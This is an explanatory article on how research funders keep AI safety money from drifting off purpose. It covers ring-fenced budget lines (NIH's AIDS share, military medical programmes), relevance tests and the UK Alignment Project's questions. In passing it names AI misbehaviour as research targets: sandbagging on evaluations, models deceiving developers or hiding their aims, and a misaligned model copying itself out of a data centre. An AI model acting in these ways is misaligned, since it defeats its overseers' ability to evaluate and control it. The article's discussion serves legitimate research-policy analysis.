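# Safeguards against drift in funding calls for AI safety research

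## How a research funding call works and what counts as drift

A funding call is a funder's public invitation to apply for research money. It sets out the scope of the work, the rules for applicants and the criteria for choosing among them. US agencies call this a solicitation. Governments and charities use funding calls to pay for research on AI safety, meaning work to keep AI systems from causing harm. Funders sometimes find that the work has drifted, meaning that it has moved away from the problem the money was for while the programme and its projects keep the AI safety label. They have several defences against drift, including separate budget lines and later reviews of what they paid for.

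Drift is easy because the label "AI safety" is broad. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Interpretability research studies which computations inside a trained model produce its answers, and so might expose a hidden aim. "Trustworthy AI" is broader than either. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency is now revising, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including privacy and fairness.

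"AI safety" means different things to different researchers, including roboticists. At a February 2025 workshop of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large US funder of basic research, researchers offered definitions of safety that ranged from a quadrotor drone not hitting the ceiling to a chatbot not inventing facts, according to the workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025). The label also covers sandbagging, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as performing below one's capabilities on evaluations, potentially to avoid further scrutiny. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts child safety and models that conceal their misalignment in the same list of priorities. A method that stops a robot from hitting a wall may do nothing about a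 future model that might deceive its developers.

Even a single term can mean different things to different groups. NIST uses "interpretability" for what a system's output means to the people using it, and "explainability" for an account of the system's underlying mechanism. Alignment researchers use "interpretability" for roughly what NIST calls explainability. An applicant whose tool shows bank customers why they were refused a loan can therefore answer a call for interpretability research in good faith.

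### From budget to renewal

Public research funding starts with a decision about what the money is for. The Strategic Research Council's *Strategic research themes* describes how this works in Finland. Each year the council collects ideas through an open survey, workshops and a consultation, then proposes themes to the government, which decides. Off-target work can first get in at this stage, if politicians choose a phrase as broad as "trustworthy AI" or put the money into a general computing budget where any computing project can compete for it. A ring-fenced line, which the funder may spend only on a stated purpose, keeps the money out of other budgets but does not make a broad phrase more specific.

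Programme staff then turn the decision into a call. The UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) invites proposals once a year on a defined list of topics, but when it contributes to activities that other funders lead, the partner may publish and manage the call, as NERC's *Strategic research* explains. One funder may therefore write a call that has to serve another's purpose. In the US, Stone (2026) promised in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* that where NSF directs research, it will specify the objective and never the method. Under that policy, a vague objective lets in nearly anything. To guard against drift when drafting the call, staff can list specific problems, as the UK AI Security Institute did for its Alignment Project, or write exclusion rules that bar whole kinds of work. They can also require every applicant to supply a threat model that explains what could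 go wrong, in which system, by what route and with what harm.

NSF gives applicants at least 90 days from the announcement, which is long enough to rewrite an existing plan in the call's vocabulary but rarely long enough to start a new line of research. Relabelling means describing already planned work in a call's terms without changing the work. Interviews about a related habit, exaggerating the future impact of research, suggest that the temptation is real. Times Higher Education reported on a study of 50 senior academics, at one British and one Australian university, who had experience of writing impact statements. *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, the researchers' article in The Conversation, reports that several interviewees spoke of creating "falsehoods" and "untruths". Exaggerating what research will lead to is different from misdescribing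 its subject, and interviews at two universities can't establish how common the habit is. Still, these were experienced academics who wrote what the form seemed to require. Requiring a threat model should make relabelling harder, because applicants would have to give a causal account that a specialist will check, which is harder than borrowing the call's vocabulary.

NSF staff first check that a proposal follows the instructions, and may return it unreviewed if it does not. In most cases, at least three outside experts then judge its scientific quality, a step called merit review, using two standard criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts. Neither criterion covers fit with the particular programme, though staff may add one that does. An elegant proof about drones can therefore outscore a clumsy first attempt at detecting deception, even if every reviewer applies the criteria correctly.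 Two defences are a specialist panel and a relevance test, which assesses whether the proposal serves the programme's purpose, separately from its scientific quality. Without such a test, the programme officer is largely responsible for judging relevance at NSF, and may weigh "special program objectives" alongside the reviews, the existing portfolio and the chance of a transformational advance.

The officer's recommendation goes to a division director for final programmatic approval. A grants officer then reviews the business, financial and policy implications and commits the money. The director is therefore normally the last person well placed to object that a good proposal does not serve the programme's purpose. An advisory board independent of the funder can raise that objection earlier, and the funder can write milestones into the terms of the award.

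Projects also change after the money arrives. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists about what prompts them to pivot. A pivot may bring a project closer to the funder's problem or take it further away, and the funder can't tell which from a progress report that counts papers. Milestones help if they concern the problem itself and the funder can stop or redirect the work.

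If nobody has sorted the earlier awards by purpose when a programme comes up for renewal, the funder will judge it on papers, trained students and money spent under its label. An off-target first round can then become the template for the next. A relevance review examines past awards to see which of them serve the programme's purpose. The review can't redirect money already awarded, but it can inform the next call.

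### What drift is and what it resembles

To call something drift, an assessor needs a reference purpose against which to judge the funded work. This may be a law, a call's text or a co-funder's stated aim. Drift can happen between the budget decision and the first awards, or between one round and the next, without anyone intending it. The nearest established term is "mission drift". *Organizational hybridity and mission drift in innovation partnerships*, a study of projects with money from Innovation Fund Denmark, uses it for the "compromising or displacement of intended goals" and links it to partners' differing timelines and understandings of purpose. Drift in a funding programme is narrower and easier to count, because an assessor can go through the awards one at a time.

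A call that funds a wide range of topics has not drifted if the funder intended that range. For example, in August 2026 NSF released 12 calls worth over $1.5 billion for foundational research across the sciences and engineering, so a grant on glaciers or graph theory would be within scope.

An AI safety funder may want breadth too. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the risk they address. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI agent will accept correction. They argue for an inclusive conception of the field, partly because tying it to human extinction shuts out researchers who care about safety for other reasons. Their counts probably lean towards older engineering topics, because they searched for words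 beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", and left out the online forums and most of the preprints where alignment researchers publish. Their argument for inclusion does not depend on these counts. A funder who accepts it can pay for noise-tolerant image classifiers without drifting, but it is drift if a funder pays for those classifiers with money set aside for the problem of deceptive models.

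A deliberate change of purpose differs from drift because somebody decides on it, which gives opponents a decision to contest. Federal records show that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had a role in initiating grant terminations across NSF, and they indicate that the White House also flagged awards to cut, according to FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026). In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed letting agencies end active grants at any time on the basis of agency priorities. NSF planned to align its own process with the proposal but has backed off for now, according to van Deelen's *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026). A power to stop projects that have drifted from their original problem can also be used to stop projects that have fallen out of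 favour.

Research can fail and still be fully relevant to the call. Suppose a team spends three years trying to detect deception from a model's internal activity, and its detector does no better than chance. The team worked on the funder's problem, and others now know something about what does not work. A funder who judged relevance by results would push applicants towards problems they are sure to solve, which in AI safety are unlikely to be the problems that worry people most.

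### One project, two verdicts

In this hypothetical example, a public agency and a charity jointly fund a research call, as NSF and Open Philanthropy did for the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. The hypothetical call is for methods that show, by proof or rigorous testing, that systems with learned components behave safely. The hypothetical charity's aim is close to the one in Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which describes the risk that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them" and harm people in the process.

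A team proposes to prove that a warehouse robot with a learned vision system will never drive into a wall. The project fits the call's text, since it has a learned component, a proof and a safety property, but it does not fit the charity's aim. The proof starts from a map of places the robot must not enter, and the robot has no aims of its own to hide. Nobody can yet draw the equivalent map for a language model that is misleading its developers. The team might reply that its proof technique will carry over to more capable systems. That may be true, and a reviewer could weigh the argument if the team made it, but the call did not require one.

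Both verdicts are right, each for its own reference purpose. A claim of drift is therefore incomplete without a reference purpose. Two funders can understand every proposal correctly and still disagree about whether the same list of grants shows drift, because they are comparing it with different purposes.

### Measuring the on-target share

The on-target share is the fraction of a programme's awarded money that goes to work serving the reference purpose. Write aᵢ for the size of grant i, and let tᵢ be 1 if the grant is on target and 0 if it is not. Then:

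on-target share = (a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + … + aₙtₙ) ÷ (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

Suppose the joint call leads to five grants worth £10 million in all.

| Invented grant | Award | On target by the call's text | On target by the charity's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that a warehouse robot never hits a wall | £3.0m | Yes | No |
| More accurate image recognition in fog, with no safety test | £2.5m | No | No |
| Survey of public trust in hospital chatbots | £2.0m | No | No |
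| Rigorous tests for sandbagging in language models | £1.5m | Yes | Yes |
| Testing a deception detector that reads a model's internal activity | £1.0m | Yes | Yes |

The share of the money that fits the call's text is (3.0 + 1.5 + 1.0) ÷ 10, or 55%, and the share that fits the charity's aim is (1.5 + 1.0) ÷ 10, or 25%. Counting grants instead of pounds would give 60% and 40%, and would not show that the two grants fitting the charity's aim are the smallest.

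Yes-or-no scoring ignores partial relevance. If an assessor gave the robot proof a score of 0.3 for methods that might transfer, the charity's figure would rise to 34%, so anyone who publishes a share should also publish the rule for doubtful cases. The share also doesn't show how much money was spent. If the next round awards £30 million and only 20% of it serves the charity's aim, the share has fallen, but spending on the charity's problem has risen from £2.5 million to £6 million, so the charity could fairly call the change drift and still prefer it.

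### What good evidence would look like

A programme with a safeguard may have a high on-target share because the right applicants happened to apply, not because the safeguard worked. To find out, a funder needs to compare the share with and without the safeguard, using judges who do not know whether it was used.

A funder could measure the effect of a relevance test with a fairly simple experiment. The funder gives the same 200 proposals to several pairs of panels, draws all the reviewers at random from one pool, and has one panel in each pair apply the test. Outside judges then classify every selected proposal against a reference purpose that the funder fixed beforehand. The judges should not know which panel chose which proposals, and ideally they read summaries that leave out the call's key terms, so that relabelling does not mislead them too. The difference between the average on-target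 shares of the panels that used the test and those that did not estimates the test's effect. The funder should also count the on-target proposals that the test rejected, because a strict enough test can raise the on-target share while excluding good work.

A funder can test a change to its process without making anyone's grant depend on the trial. *Experimental Approaches to Improving Research Funding Programs* (2024), the proceedings of a workshop held by the US National Academies, includes among the possible designs "shadow experiments", in which a funder tries out a variation alongside its normal process. A shadow experiment cannot show how applicants would have written their proposals had they known about the test. A funder would have to vary the call itself to learn that.

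Such comparisons are rare for any feature of research funding. The National Academies proceedings describe the evidence on how particular programme elements affect particular goals as inadequate, with an "overwhelming reliance on nonexperimental data". Two years later, *Science Agencies Need Metascience Units* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, made much the same complaint about US science agencies. *The experimental research funders handbook*, which the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) compiled from funders' own trials, calls detailed accounts of such experiments "relatively rare".

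Most existing experiments concern questions other than drift. One at Harvard Medical School, summarised in the National Academies proceedings, found that reviewers gave lower scores to more novel proposals. RoRI is working on trials of distributed peer review, partial lotteries, AI-assisted choice of reviewers and desk rejection (turning proposals away before full review). Only desk rejection comes close to addressing drift, since a funder can use it to remove out-of-scope proposals.

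Most evidence about safeguards is therefore weaker. A before-and-after comparison misleads if the field changed in the meantime, as AI almost certainly did. Comparing one programme with another is risky because programmes differ in so many other ways. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, which covers Norwegian and Swiss schemes, found that "targeted funding" referred to a wide variety of objectives and designs. A relevance review without a comparison group can measure the on-target share but cannot explain it, and a funder's description of its own rules shows only that the rules exist. Evidence from other fields may not apply to AI safety, because reviewers of HIV research can ask how a project bears on a known virus, whereas reviewers of AI safety research must often judge claims about systems more capable than any they can examine.

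## Ring-fenced budget lines

Funders ring-fence money in several ways, which differ mainly in who can undo them. A budget line set in law lasts until the legislature changes it. The *National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act of 1993* has required the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to keep its AIDS money in a separate budget. A fixed percentage ties the protected amount to the size of a larger budget. NIH reserved about 10% of its spending for AIDS research from the early 1990s to 2015, under an informal agreement with Congress. An agency can also make an internal allocation, which its next director may reverse. In a pooled fund, such as the UK-led Alignment Project, several backers contribute money for a stated purpose, and any of them may decline to contribute again.

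The argument that ring-fencing prevents drift assumes that other priorities cannot absorb the money, that the money's label determines which projects are eligible, and that someone enforces the label. Accountants can check the first assumption, but it matters least for drift. A ministry can comply with the ring-fence by spending its whole safety budget on projects that its own staff have coded as AI safety, even if most of those projects fall outside the research the budget was meant to fund.

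The protection therefore has to come from the label and its enforcement. Even a precise label does little good if the people who apply it gain by reading it loosely. A ring-fence can itself give them a reason to do so, because it obliges them to spend the money. When good safety proposals are scarce, an officer with a general budget can fund something else, but one with a safety budget has to find projects that can pass as safety, accept weak ones or hand money back.

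### The AIDS share at NIH

In fiscal year 1991 NIH spent $800 million on AIDS, or 9.7% of its budget. In *AIDS Research at the NIH*, the activists Gonsalves and Harrington (1992) complained that 18 institutes, centres and divisions were running AIDS programmes with no coordination. Money could also be diverted within the AIDS budget. In 1990 Congress earmarked $40 million for research on children with AIDS without adding any funds, so NIH took the money from its trials for adults.

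In 1993 Congress put NIH's Office of AIDS Research in charge of the agency's AIDS money. Under the U.S. Code's *Comprehensive plan for expenditure of appropriations*, the office's director receives all of that money, divides it among the institutes according to a plan and must ensure that they follow the plan. But the heads of the institutes still approve specific projects. The office could decide how much AIDS money the heart institute got, for example, but the institute chose the projects and coded them as AIDS research.

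Kaiser (2015) reported in *What does a disease deserve?*, in Science, that about half of NIH's AIDS research money went through institutes that did not focus primarily on infectious disease. Each had an AIDS allocation to spend every year. If good HIV proposals ran short, an institute could count more kinds of project as HIV research or fund HIV projects it would otherwise have turned down. According to Science's *NIH drops special 10% set-aside for AIDS research*, some institutes stretched the definition and others relaxed their standards.

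Funders can have a reasonable argument for stretching what a ring-fenced budget line covers. The Institute of Medicine's *AIDS and Behavior* (1994) reviewed a decade of AIDS grants at three institutes. It found that the National Institute on Drug Abuse counted work on new addiction medicines as AIDS-related, because the medicines were meant to stop the kinds of drug use that put people at risk of HIV. A good treatment for heroin addiction probably would prevent infections, but by that reasoning almost any research on treating injecting drug users qualifies, whether or not anyone in the project studies HIV. By fiscal 1993, AIDS money made up 31% of the drug abuse institute's budget. The alcohol institute counted certain grants as AIDS-related in some years but not in others.

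A review of the National Cancer Institute by Michael Bishop, a Nobel laureate, and Paul Calabresi was harsher. They found that a major portion of the institute's AIDS money paid for work that could be called AIDS research only by a great stretch, according to Treatment Action Group's *House Republican Plan Calls for AIDS Research Dollars to Be Mixed*. The group, which was campaigning to keep the AIDS budget separate, argued that unless AIDS money was designated as such, nobody could assess how the institutes were using it or recover what they had misspent. This is an advantage of ring-fencing, which gives a reviewer a list of grants and a purpose to check them against.

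For a long time, NIH had no settled definition of AIDS research to check projects against. In 1996 an outside panel of more than 100 scientists and other experts asked for "a clear definition of AIDS and AIDS-related research" (NIH, 1996). Eighteen years later, another group of advisers recommended developing criteria for what counts as HIV/AIDS research. The institutes were still coding their projects inconsistently, and reviewers found it hard to tell which basic science was relevant, according to *HIV/AIDS Research Portfolio Review Working Groups Submits Science Priorities Report* (2014), a bulletin from COSSA, an association of social science societies.

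NIH published guidelines on AIDS funding in August 2015. *Update on the Office of AIDS Research* (Eisinger, 2015) listed work that AIDS money would no longer support, including malaria studies with no HIV component, immunology of general relevance, and studies of behaviour in which HIV is "just mentioned as potentially relevant". For mixed projects, the office introduced a sliding scale. Projects with less than 10% AIDS content would get no AIDS money, those with 10–25% could draw a quarter of their funding from the AIDS budget, and those with 26–50% could draw half. Above 75%, the AIDS budget could fund the whole project. Every step after the first rounded up, so a $1 million project with 26% AIDS content could charge $500,000 to the AIDS budget. The scale was still much stricter than letting each institute decide.

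It is hard to say how much of the money had gone to work outside its purpose. In a pilot analysis that Kaiser describes, NIH staff found that 15% of AIDS grants did not mention HIV or AIDS in the title or abstract. This test is crude because it would wrongly flag a basic study of immune cells that vaccine researchers needed, and it would miss any unrelated project whose authors had added a sentence about HIV. A larger grant-by-grant review followed in 2015. Science reported that investigators sometimes did not know that AIDS money was paying for their work. In those cases the institute had applied the AIDS label, so no safeguard aimed at applicants would have caught it.

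There is less evidence of lower standards. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded 42% of its AIDS proposals in 2012 and 18% of the rest. The gap could mean that the institute had more AIDS money than good AIDS proposals, or that the AIDS applicants were better. Senator Bill Cassidy, who cited the figures, wanted to move AIDS money to other diseases.

NIH dropped the 10% share for AIDS research partly because definitions had been stretched, and partly because critics thought the spending was out of proportion to US deaths. Annual US deaths directly attributed to HIV had fallen from 45,000 in 1995 to 7,000 in 2013, while the AIDS budget kept growing with NIH's overall budget. Members of Congress asked why NIH spent about 100 times as much per AIDS death as per death from heart disease. Defenders pointed to the epidemic abroad, progress towards a vaccine and benefits for other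 diseases, such as hepatitis B drugs that came out of AIDS research. Congress stopped instructing NIH to keep the share, and in December 2015 NIH's director, Francis Collins, told his advisers that the case for it was "not a defensible one". Institutes could be more selective once they no longer had to hit a total, and Collins said that ending the share had freed NIH to refocus its AIDS research.

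The separate AIDS budget outlasted the percentage rule because only Congress could abolish it. In fiscal 2016 AIDS research stayed at about $3 billion, according to KFF's *NIH AIDS Research Budget To Remain About $3B In FY16*, while NIH's total rose 6.6%, according to The ASCO Post's *An Increase for the National Institutes of Health Budget*. Under the percentage rule, AIDS research would have received roughly $200 million of that increase. By fiscal 2024 the AIDS budget was $3.294 billion, according to the NIH Office of AIDS Research's *FY 2026 NIH HIV/AIDS Professional Judgment Budget*, or about 7% of the $47.3 billion NIH total given in the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*.

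The line has also survived a proposed cut. The White House asked Congress to reduce AIDS research to $1.91 billion for fiscal 2026, but the budget stayed at $3.288 billion, according to the NIH Office of AIDS Research's *Congressional Justification FY 2027* (2026). The request for 2027 is $2.69 billion. A line in law has protected the amount fairly well for a decade, though not against inflation. It did much less to keep the research to its intended purpose until NIH wrote down what the money was for.

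### The genome project's ethics share

The 1993 Act also requires NIH's genome centre to spend at least 5% of its money on the ethical and legal issues that the Human Genome Project raised. The director may spend less if too few ethics proposals pass peer review, but has to certify this to Congress. The AIDS institutes had no such option. When good ethics proposals run short, the director can spend the money on genetics instead, which removes much of the incentive to stretch the definition of ethics.

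In 1992 the House Committee on Government Operations concluded that the genome programme lacked a way to turn its research into policy, and called for an independent body to advise on genetic information. Researchers could write about genetic discrimination by insurers, as the programme intended, and still have no route to anyone who could regulate insurers. An AI safety line could have the same problem. Papers are enough if the line's purpose is to produce research on detecting deception, but if its purpose is to make deployed models safer, the on-target share will look healthy whether or not any developer uses the results.

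### The military's medical research lines

Each year the US Congress adds money to the defence budget for research on particular diseases, through what are now the Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs. Mendez (2022), in *Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs*, traces them to a campaign for breast cancer research. Congress gave the Department of Defense $25 million for this research in fiscal 1992. The next year some members wanted to move unspent weapons money to the National Cancer Institute, but a budget law kept defence and domestic spending apart, so Congress put $210 million for breast cancer into the defence budget. By fiscal 2022 the programmes received $1.55 billion a year and had covered more than 50 topics over three decades.

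Whether this counts as drift depends on which purpose the spending is judged against. A breast cancer grant serves the purpose Congress attached to the budget line, but it does not obviously serve the department's purpose of keeping troops fit to fight. In 2016 congressional negotiators complained that most of nearly $10 billion in medical research money since 1992 had gone to work outside the department's core medical mission. The Senate had voted to limit the money to research benefiting members of the armed forces, but the final law left that restriction out. Supporters of the programmes reply that soldiers, veterans and their families get these diseases too, though that is true of almost any disease.

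The topic labels can be interpreted broadly here as well. Exposure to burn pits, in which troops burned waste in the open, was not an eligible topic in fiscal 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs Funding for FY2025* (2025), a researcher could still have applied under respiratory health or pulmonary fibrosis. This flexibility probably did good, since burn pits are plainly a military problem, but it also shows that a list of topics may do little to constrain an applicant whose work touches several of them.

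These lines are more exposed to politics than the AIDS budget because the department does not ask for the money and Congress has to add it again each year. Mendez counts 19 topics that lasted four years or less. One was the genetics of food allergy, which received $4.4 million over two years. Its nine grants led to 17 journal articles, but the department has not said clearly whether the findings contributed to military medicine or whether more research would have been worthwhile.

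Congress normally funds the Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs (CDMRP) with a document that names the diseases and the amounts. In fiscal 2025 it funded the government through a full-year stopgap law and provided $650 million for the programmes, 58% less than in 2022. The Congressional Research Service could not find such a document for that year and had to get its list of 12 programmes from the Department of Defense. In fiscal 2026 Congress provided $1.27 billion for 34 programmes (CDMRP, 2026; Congressional Research Service, *Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs Funding for FY2026*, 2026).

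| Programme | Fiscal 2025 ($ million) | Fiscal 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 130 | 145 |
| Ovarian cancer | 15 | 50 |
| Lung cancer | No line of its own | 20 |
| Parkinson's disease | No line of its own | 16 |
| Spinal cord injury | No line of its own | 33 |
| General medical programme | 150 | 370 |
| All programmes | 650 | 1,270 |

Some topics with no line in 2025 could still compete for money from broader programmes. Parkinson's was one of 56 conditions eligible for the $150 million general medical programme, and lung cancer researchers could apply to a general cancer programme. But spinal cord injury, one of the topics most relevant to the military, had neither its own line nor a place among the 56 conditions.

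Swings like these damage a field whose research takes years, even when every grant is on target. Mendez notes that the programmes' planners struggle to set long-term goals when they do not know whether a topic will have money next year. In 2025, the ring-fence bound the department to the total, which Congress had put into law, but not to the detailed purposes. Congress customarily left those to an accompanying document, which was missing that year.

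### Lines for AI safety

Governments have set aside money for AI safety mainly by funding institutes. For fiscal 2024, the US Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million to establish an AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a brief that stresses national security risks, voluntary standards and American competitiveness. The UK had made a similar change in February 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Both governments announced the changes, so neither case is drift. But a budget line for an institute funds whatever its current brief contains, and a minister can usually rewrite that brief without asking the legislature.

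Canada committed C$50 million over five years to its AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024. The multi-year commitment gives researchers more security than the annual American lines do, but it doesn't specify how the money is split between alignment and work on other harms from AI. The European Commission funds much of its research on trustworthy AI through Horizon Europe, a general research programme whose topics it revises every couple of years, which makes this funding closer to an internal allocation than to a budget line set in law.

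The most technically specific US proposal was in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, with the renamed NIST centre and NSF. Control here means methods for keeping an AI system within limits even if it does not share its developers' goals. The plan did not specify funding for the programme, and a White House plan cannot appropriate money. To become a ring-fenced line, the programme would need a vote in Congress or an allocation from one of the agencies' budgets.

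The plan's stated reason for the research was that developers poorly understand how their most advanced models work, which makes the models hard to rely on in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. Much alignment research would serve that reference purpose, but so would a project to stop doctored images from fooling a drone's camera. A programme could spend its whole budget on such projects and comply with the plan's wording without ever studying a model that hides its aims. Robustness is the easiest of the three terms to stretch. It covers work on noise and outliers, where Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found their largest group of safety papers.

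NIH's experience suggests that funders should define what a budget line covers when they create it. NIH took more than twenty years after the 1993 law to publish guidelines on what AIDS money could fund, and AIDS, which has a known cause, is probably easier to define than AI alignment. A line for alignment would need to name the problems it covers and let someone who does not have to spend the allocation decide doubtful cases. An agency that shares the money among its robotics, security and machine learning divisions and lets each classify its own projects would repeat the arrangement that failed at NIH.

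### Whether a ring-fence also caps spending

Some people who want more safety research oppose ring-fencing because a protected amount can become a maximum. An official who manages a £10 million safety budget line may tell every safety researcher to apply there, and the general computing programme may stop funding safety work it would once have supported.

Kaiser reports that lawmakers agreed both to limit AIDS research to 10% of NIH's budget and to maintain it at that level. In its early years the limit may have held back AIDS research, because institute directors asked for $1.33 billion for AIDS in fiscal 1993 and the president's budget offered them $873 million. There is also evidence that general funds became harder for AIDS projects to get. After the 2015 guidelines, NIMH, the mental health institute, warned applicants that good AIDS projects outside the new priorities could in principle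 receive some non-AIDS money but were unlikely to.

By 2015, however, the 10% share was keeping AIDS spending up. Once it was gone, AIDS research fell to about 7% of the NIH total. If the share had been a binding ceiling, AIDS spending should have risen faster than the rest of NIH. The heart institute's success rates also support this, since it could hardly have funded 42% of its AIDS proposals if money had been short. A cap holds back research only when there are more good on-target proposals than the line can fund.

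Careful drafting can remove some of the risks of ring-fencing. The genome law sets a minimum, "not less than 5 percent", and the centre may spend more. The American AI Safety Institute's "up to $10 million" was a maximum with no minimum, so it limited spending without protecting any. A legislature that wants to protect alignment research without capping it can set a minimum, state that general programmes remain open to the same work, and let the agency carry money over when good proposals are scarce.

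A budget line that is too small may also keep a field small. Officials sometimes resist new money by arguing that a field has too few researchers to use it well. But Thomas Insel, who ran the mental health institute until 2015, told Kaiser that after a large increase in autism funding "we saw better proposals". That is one director's impression of one field, but it suggests that a funder should not size an alignment line solely by the number of good proposals it receives today. The carry-over rule matters more in the early years of such a line, because many of the researchers have yet to enter the field.

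## Calls that name specific alignment problems

A funder that has reserved money for alignment still has to tell applicants which problems the money is for. In its call, the funder can list questions precise enough for applicants to tell whether their project answers one, rather than using a broad label such as "safe AI".

A call that names a specific alignment problem identifies the kind of system, the failure that worries the funder and the result that would count as an answer. For example, a funder might ask whether a monitor that reads a language model's internal activity can tell when the model is deliberately failing a test, which is known as sandbagging. The system is a language model, the failure is sandbagging, and the answer would be a detection rate on models that the researchers know to be sandbagging. Such a specific question makes it harder for applicants to relabel unrelated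 work. A team that improves image recognition in fog can truthfully call its work "robust AI", but it would have to run different experiments to answer the question about the monitor.

The list also has to be binding. If a funder accepts any interesting proposal, even the most exact questions are only suggestions. Several AI safety funders have written careful questions and then told applicants that they need not answer them.

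### The Alignment Project's questions

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the public funders UKRI and ARIA, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and two companies, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Later backers included OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

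These are large sums for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the launch with the technical alignment grants of Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, which totaled about $12 million the year before. The £15 million was worth about $20 million at the time. When a call offers that much money, its list of questions can influence what the whole field works on.

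UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the fund to projects that address either of two questions. The control question is how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if they try to. For example, developers might restrict what a model can do or use other models to monitor it. The alignment question is how to design systems that do not try to take such actions.

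The warehouse robot in the earlier hypothetical example fits neither of the two questions, because a robot that hits a wall does not threaten collective security and has not attempted anything. The questions are stricter than UK AISI's definition of alignment on the fund's home page, which covers AI that works towards our goals "without unintended or harmful behaviours". Misreading a road sign in fog is an unintended behaviour, so a vision project could meet the definition but fit neither question.

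Below the two questions is a longer agenda. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* divides it into 11 areas, arranged roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical:

- information theory and cryptography
- computational complexity theory
- economic theory and game theory
- probabilistic methods
- learning theory
- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
- cognitive science
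- interpretability
- benchmark design and evaluation
- methods for post-training and elicitation (adjusting a trained model and drawing out what it can do)
- AI control

UK AISI arranged the agenda by discipline to attract people from outside the field. Its *Alignment Project Application Guidance* invites researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". A cryptographer who has never read an alignment paper can turn to the cryptography questions and find the problems alignment researchers want cryptographers to solve, which a call for "safe AI" would not identify.

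A drawback of this arrangement is that most of the headings name methods, so an economist can find "economic theory and game theory", recognise familiar tools and propose a paper they already planned to write. The application form asks applicants to choose the area their proposal mostly concerns and to explain in a 500-word problem statement why the problem is relevant to the priorities, but it does not ask which listed question the project would answer. Adding that field would take applicants a minute and give the funder a record to check when it later reviews its awards.

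### How strictly the list binds

Alongside its detailed agenda, UK AISI welcomes projects that address the control or alignment question "even if they aren't focused on a problem outlined below", and it refers applicants to other lists of problems by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. On this reading, UK AISI fixes the purpose but lets applicants choose the problem, which is a sensible way to combine focus with new ideas.

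Other documents for the same round are less strict. The application guidance introduces the two questions with the words "Priority research questions include", which suggests there may be others. It also requires proposals to fit the fund's objectives but only "particularly" welcomes those that fit the research priorities. Formally, the stricter text should take precedence, since the guidance refers applicants to the priorities for the full scope. The guidance then encourages anyone who is uncertain to apply and let the funder decide.

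One applicant pointed out that the two questions were quite broad compared with the listed areas, and asked whether grants would go only to those areas. UK AISI replied in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that the fund seeks alignment with its priorities but is "open to innovative topics relevant to AI safety". That answer brings back the broad label that the questions were supposed to replace. UK AISI also said that work on data privacy or on software and hardware security was in scope if linked to AI safety and security risks, and that projects on vision models were eligible if they could show relevance to AI safety.

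Each of these answers is reasonable on its own. Hardware security matters if a misaligned model might try to copy itself out of a data centre, and vision models can be misaligned too. But a privacy researcher who read only the answers would conclude that a sentence linking the project to "AI safety risks" was enough, when the two questions require a link to something an AI system might attempt. Reviewers scored every application for relevance and could still reject such a project. The funder could have avoided this by applying the same test in every answer, such as "Yes, if the project would help prevent an AI system from attempting a dangerous action or from carrying out one it attempts."

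In a pooled fund, the shared questions do not fully determine what any one backer pays for, because the guidance allows each member of the coalition to score applications by its own criteria. The backers also describe the fund's purpose differently. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* presents it largely as a way to build public trust in AI and encourage its adoption. A survey of patients' trust in hospital chatbots would serve that aim but answer neither of UK AISI's questions. The two questions are therefore the better standard for judging drift in the fund.

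### The second round

When UK AISI announced the first awards in February 2026, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to run other academic grant programmes.

There is therefore no second call to compare with the first, but UK AISI has published two versions of the agenda's introduction. The Alignment Project posted one on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, while the first round was open. The other is on the fund's website, with a 2026 notice about the expected reopening. The two scope questions are identical in both. The forum version labels them "AI Control" and "AI Alignment" and says the drafters deliberately chose areas they thought the AI safety community underrated. It also acknowledges that many of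 the alignment questions concern scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI on work they cannot easily check), particularly debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. The website version omits the labels and both remarks. These differences do not change what is in scope, and they may reflect different audiences rather than revisions.

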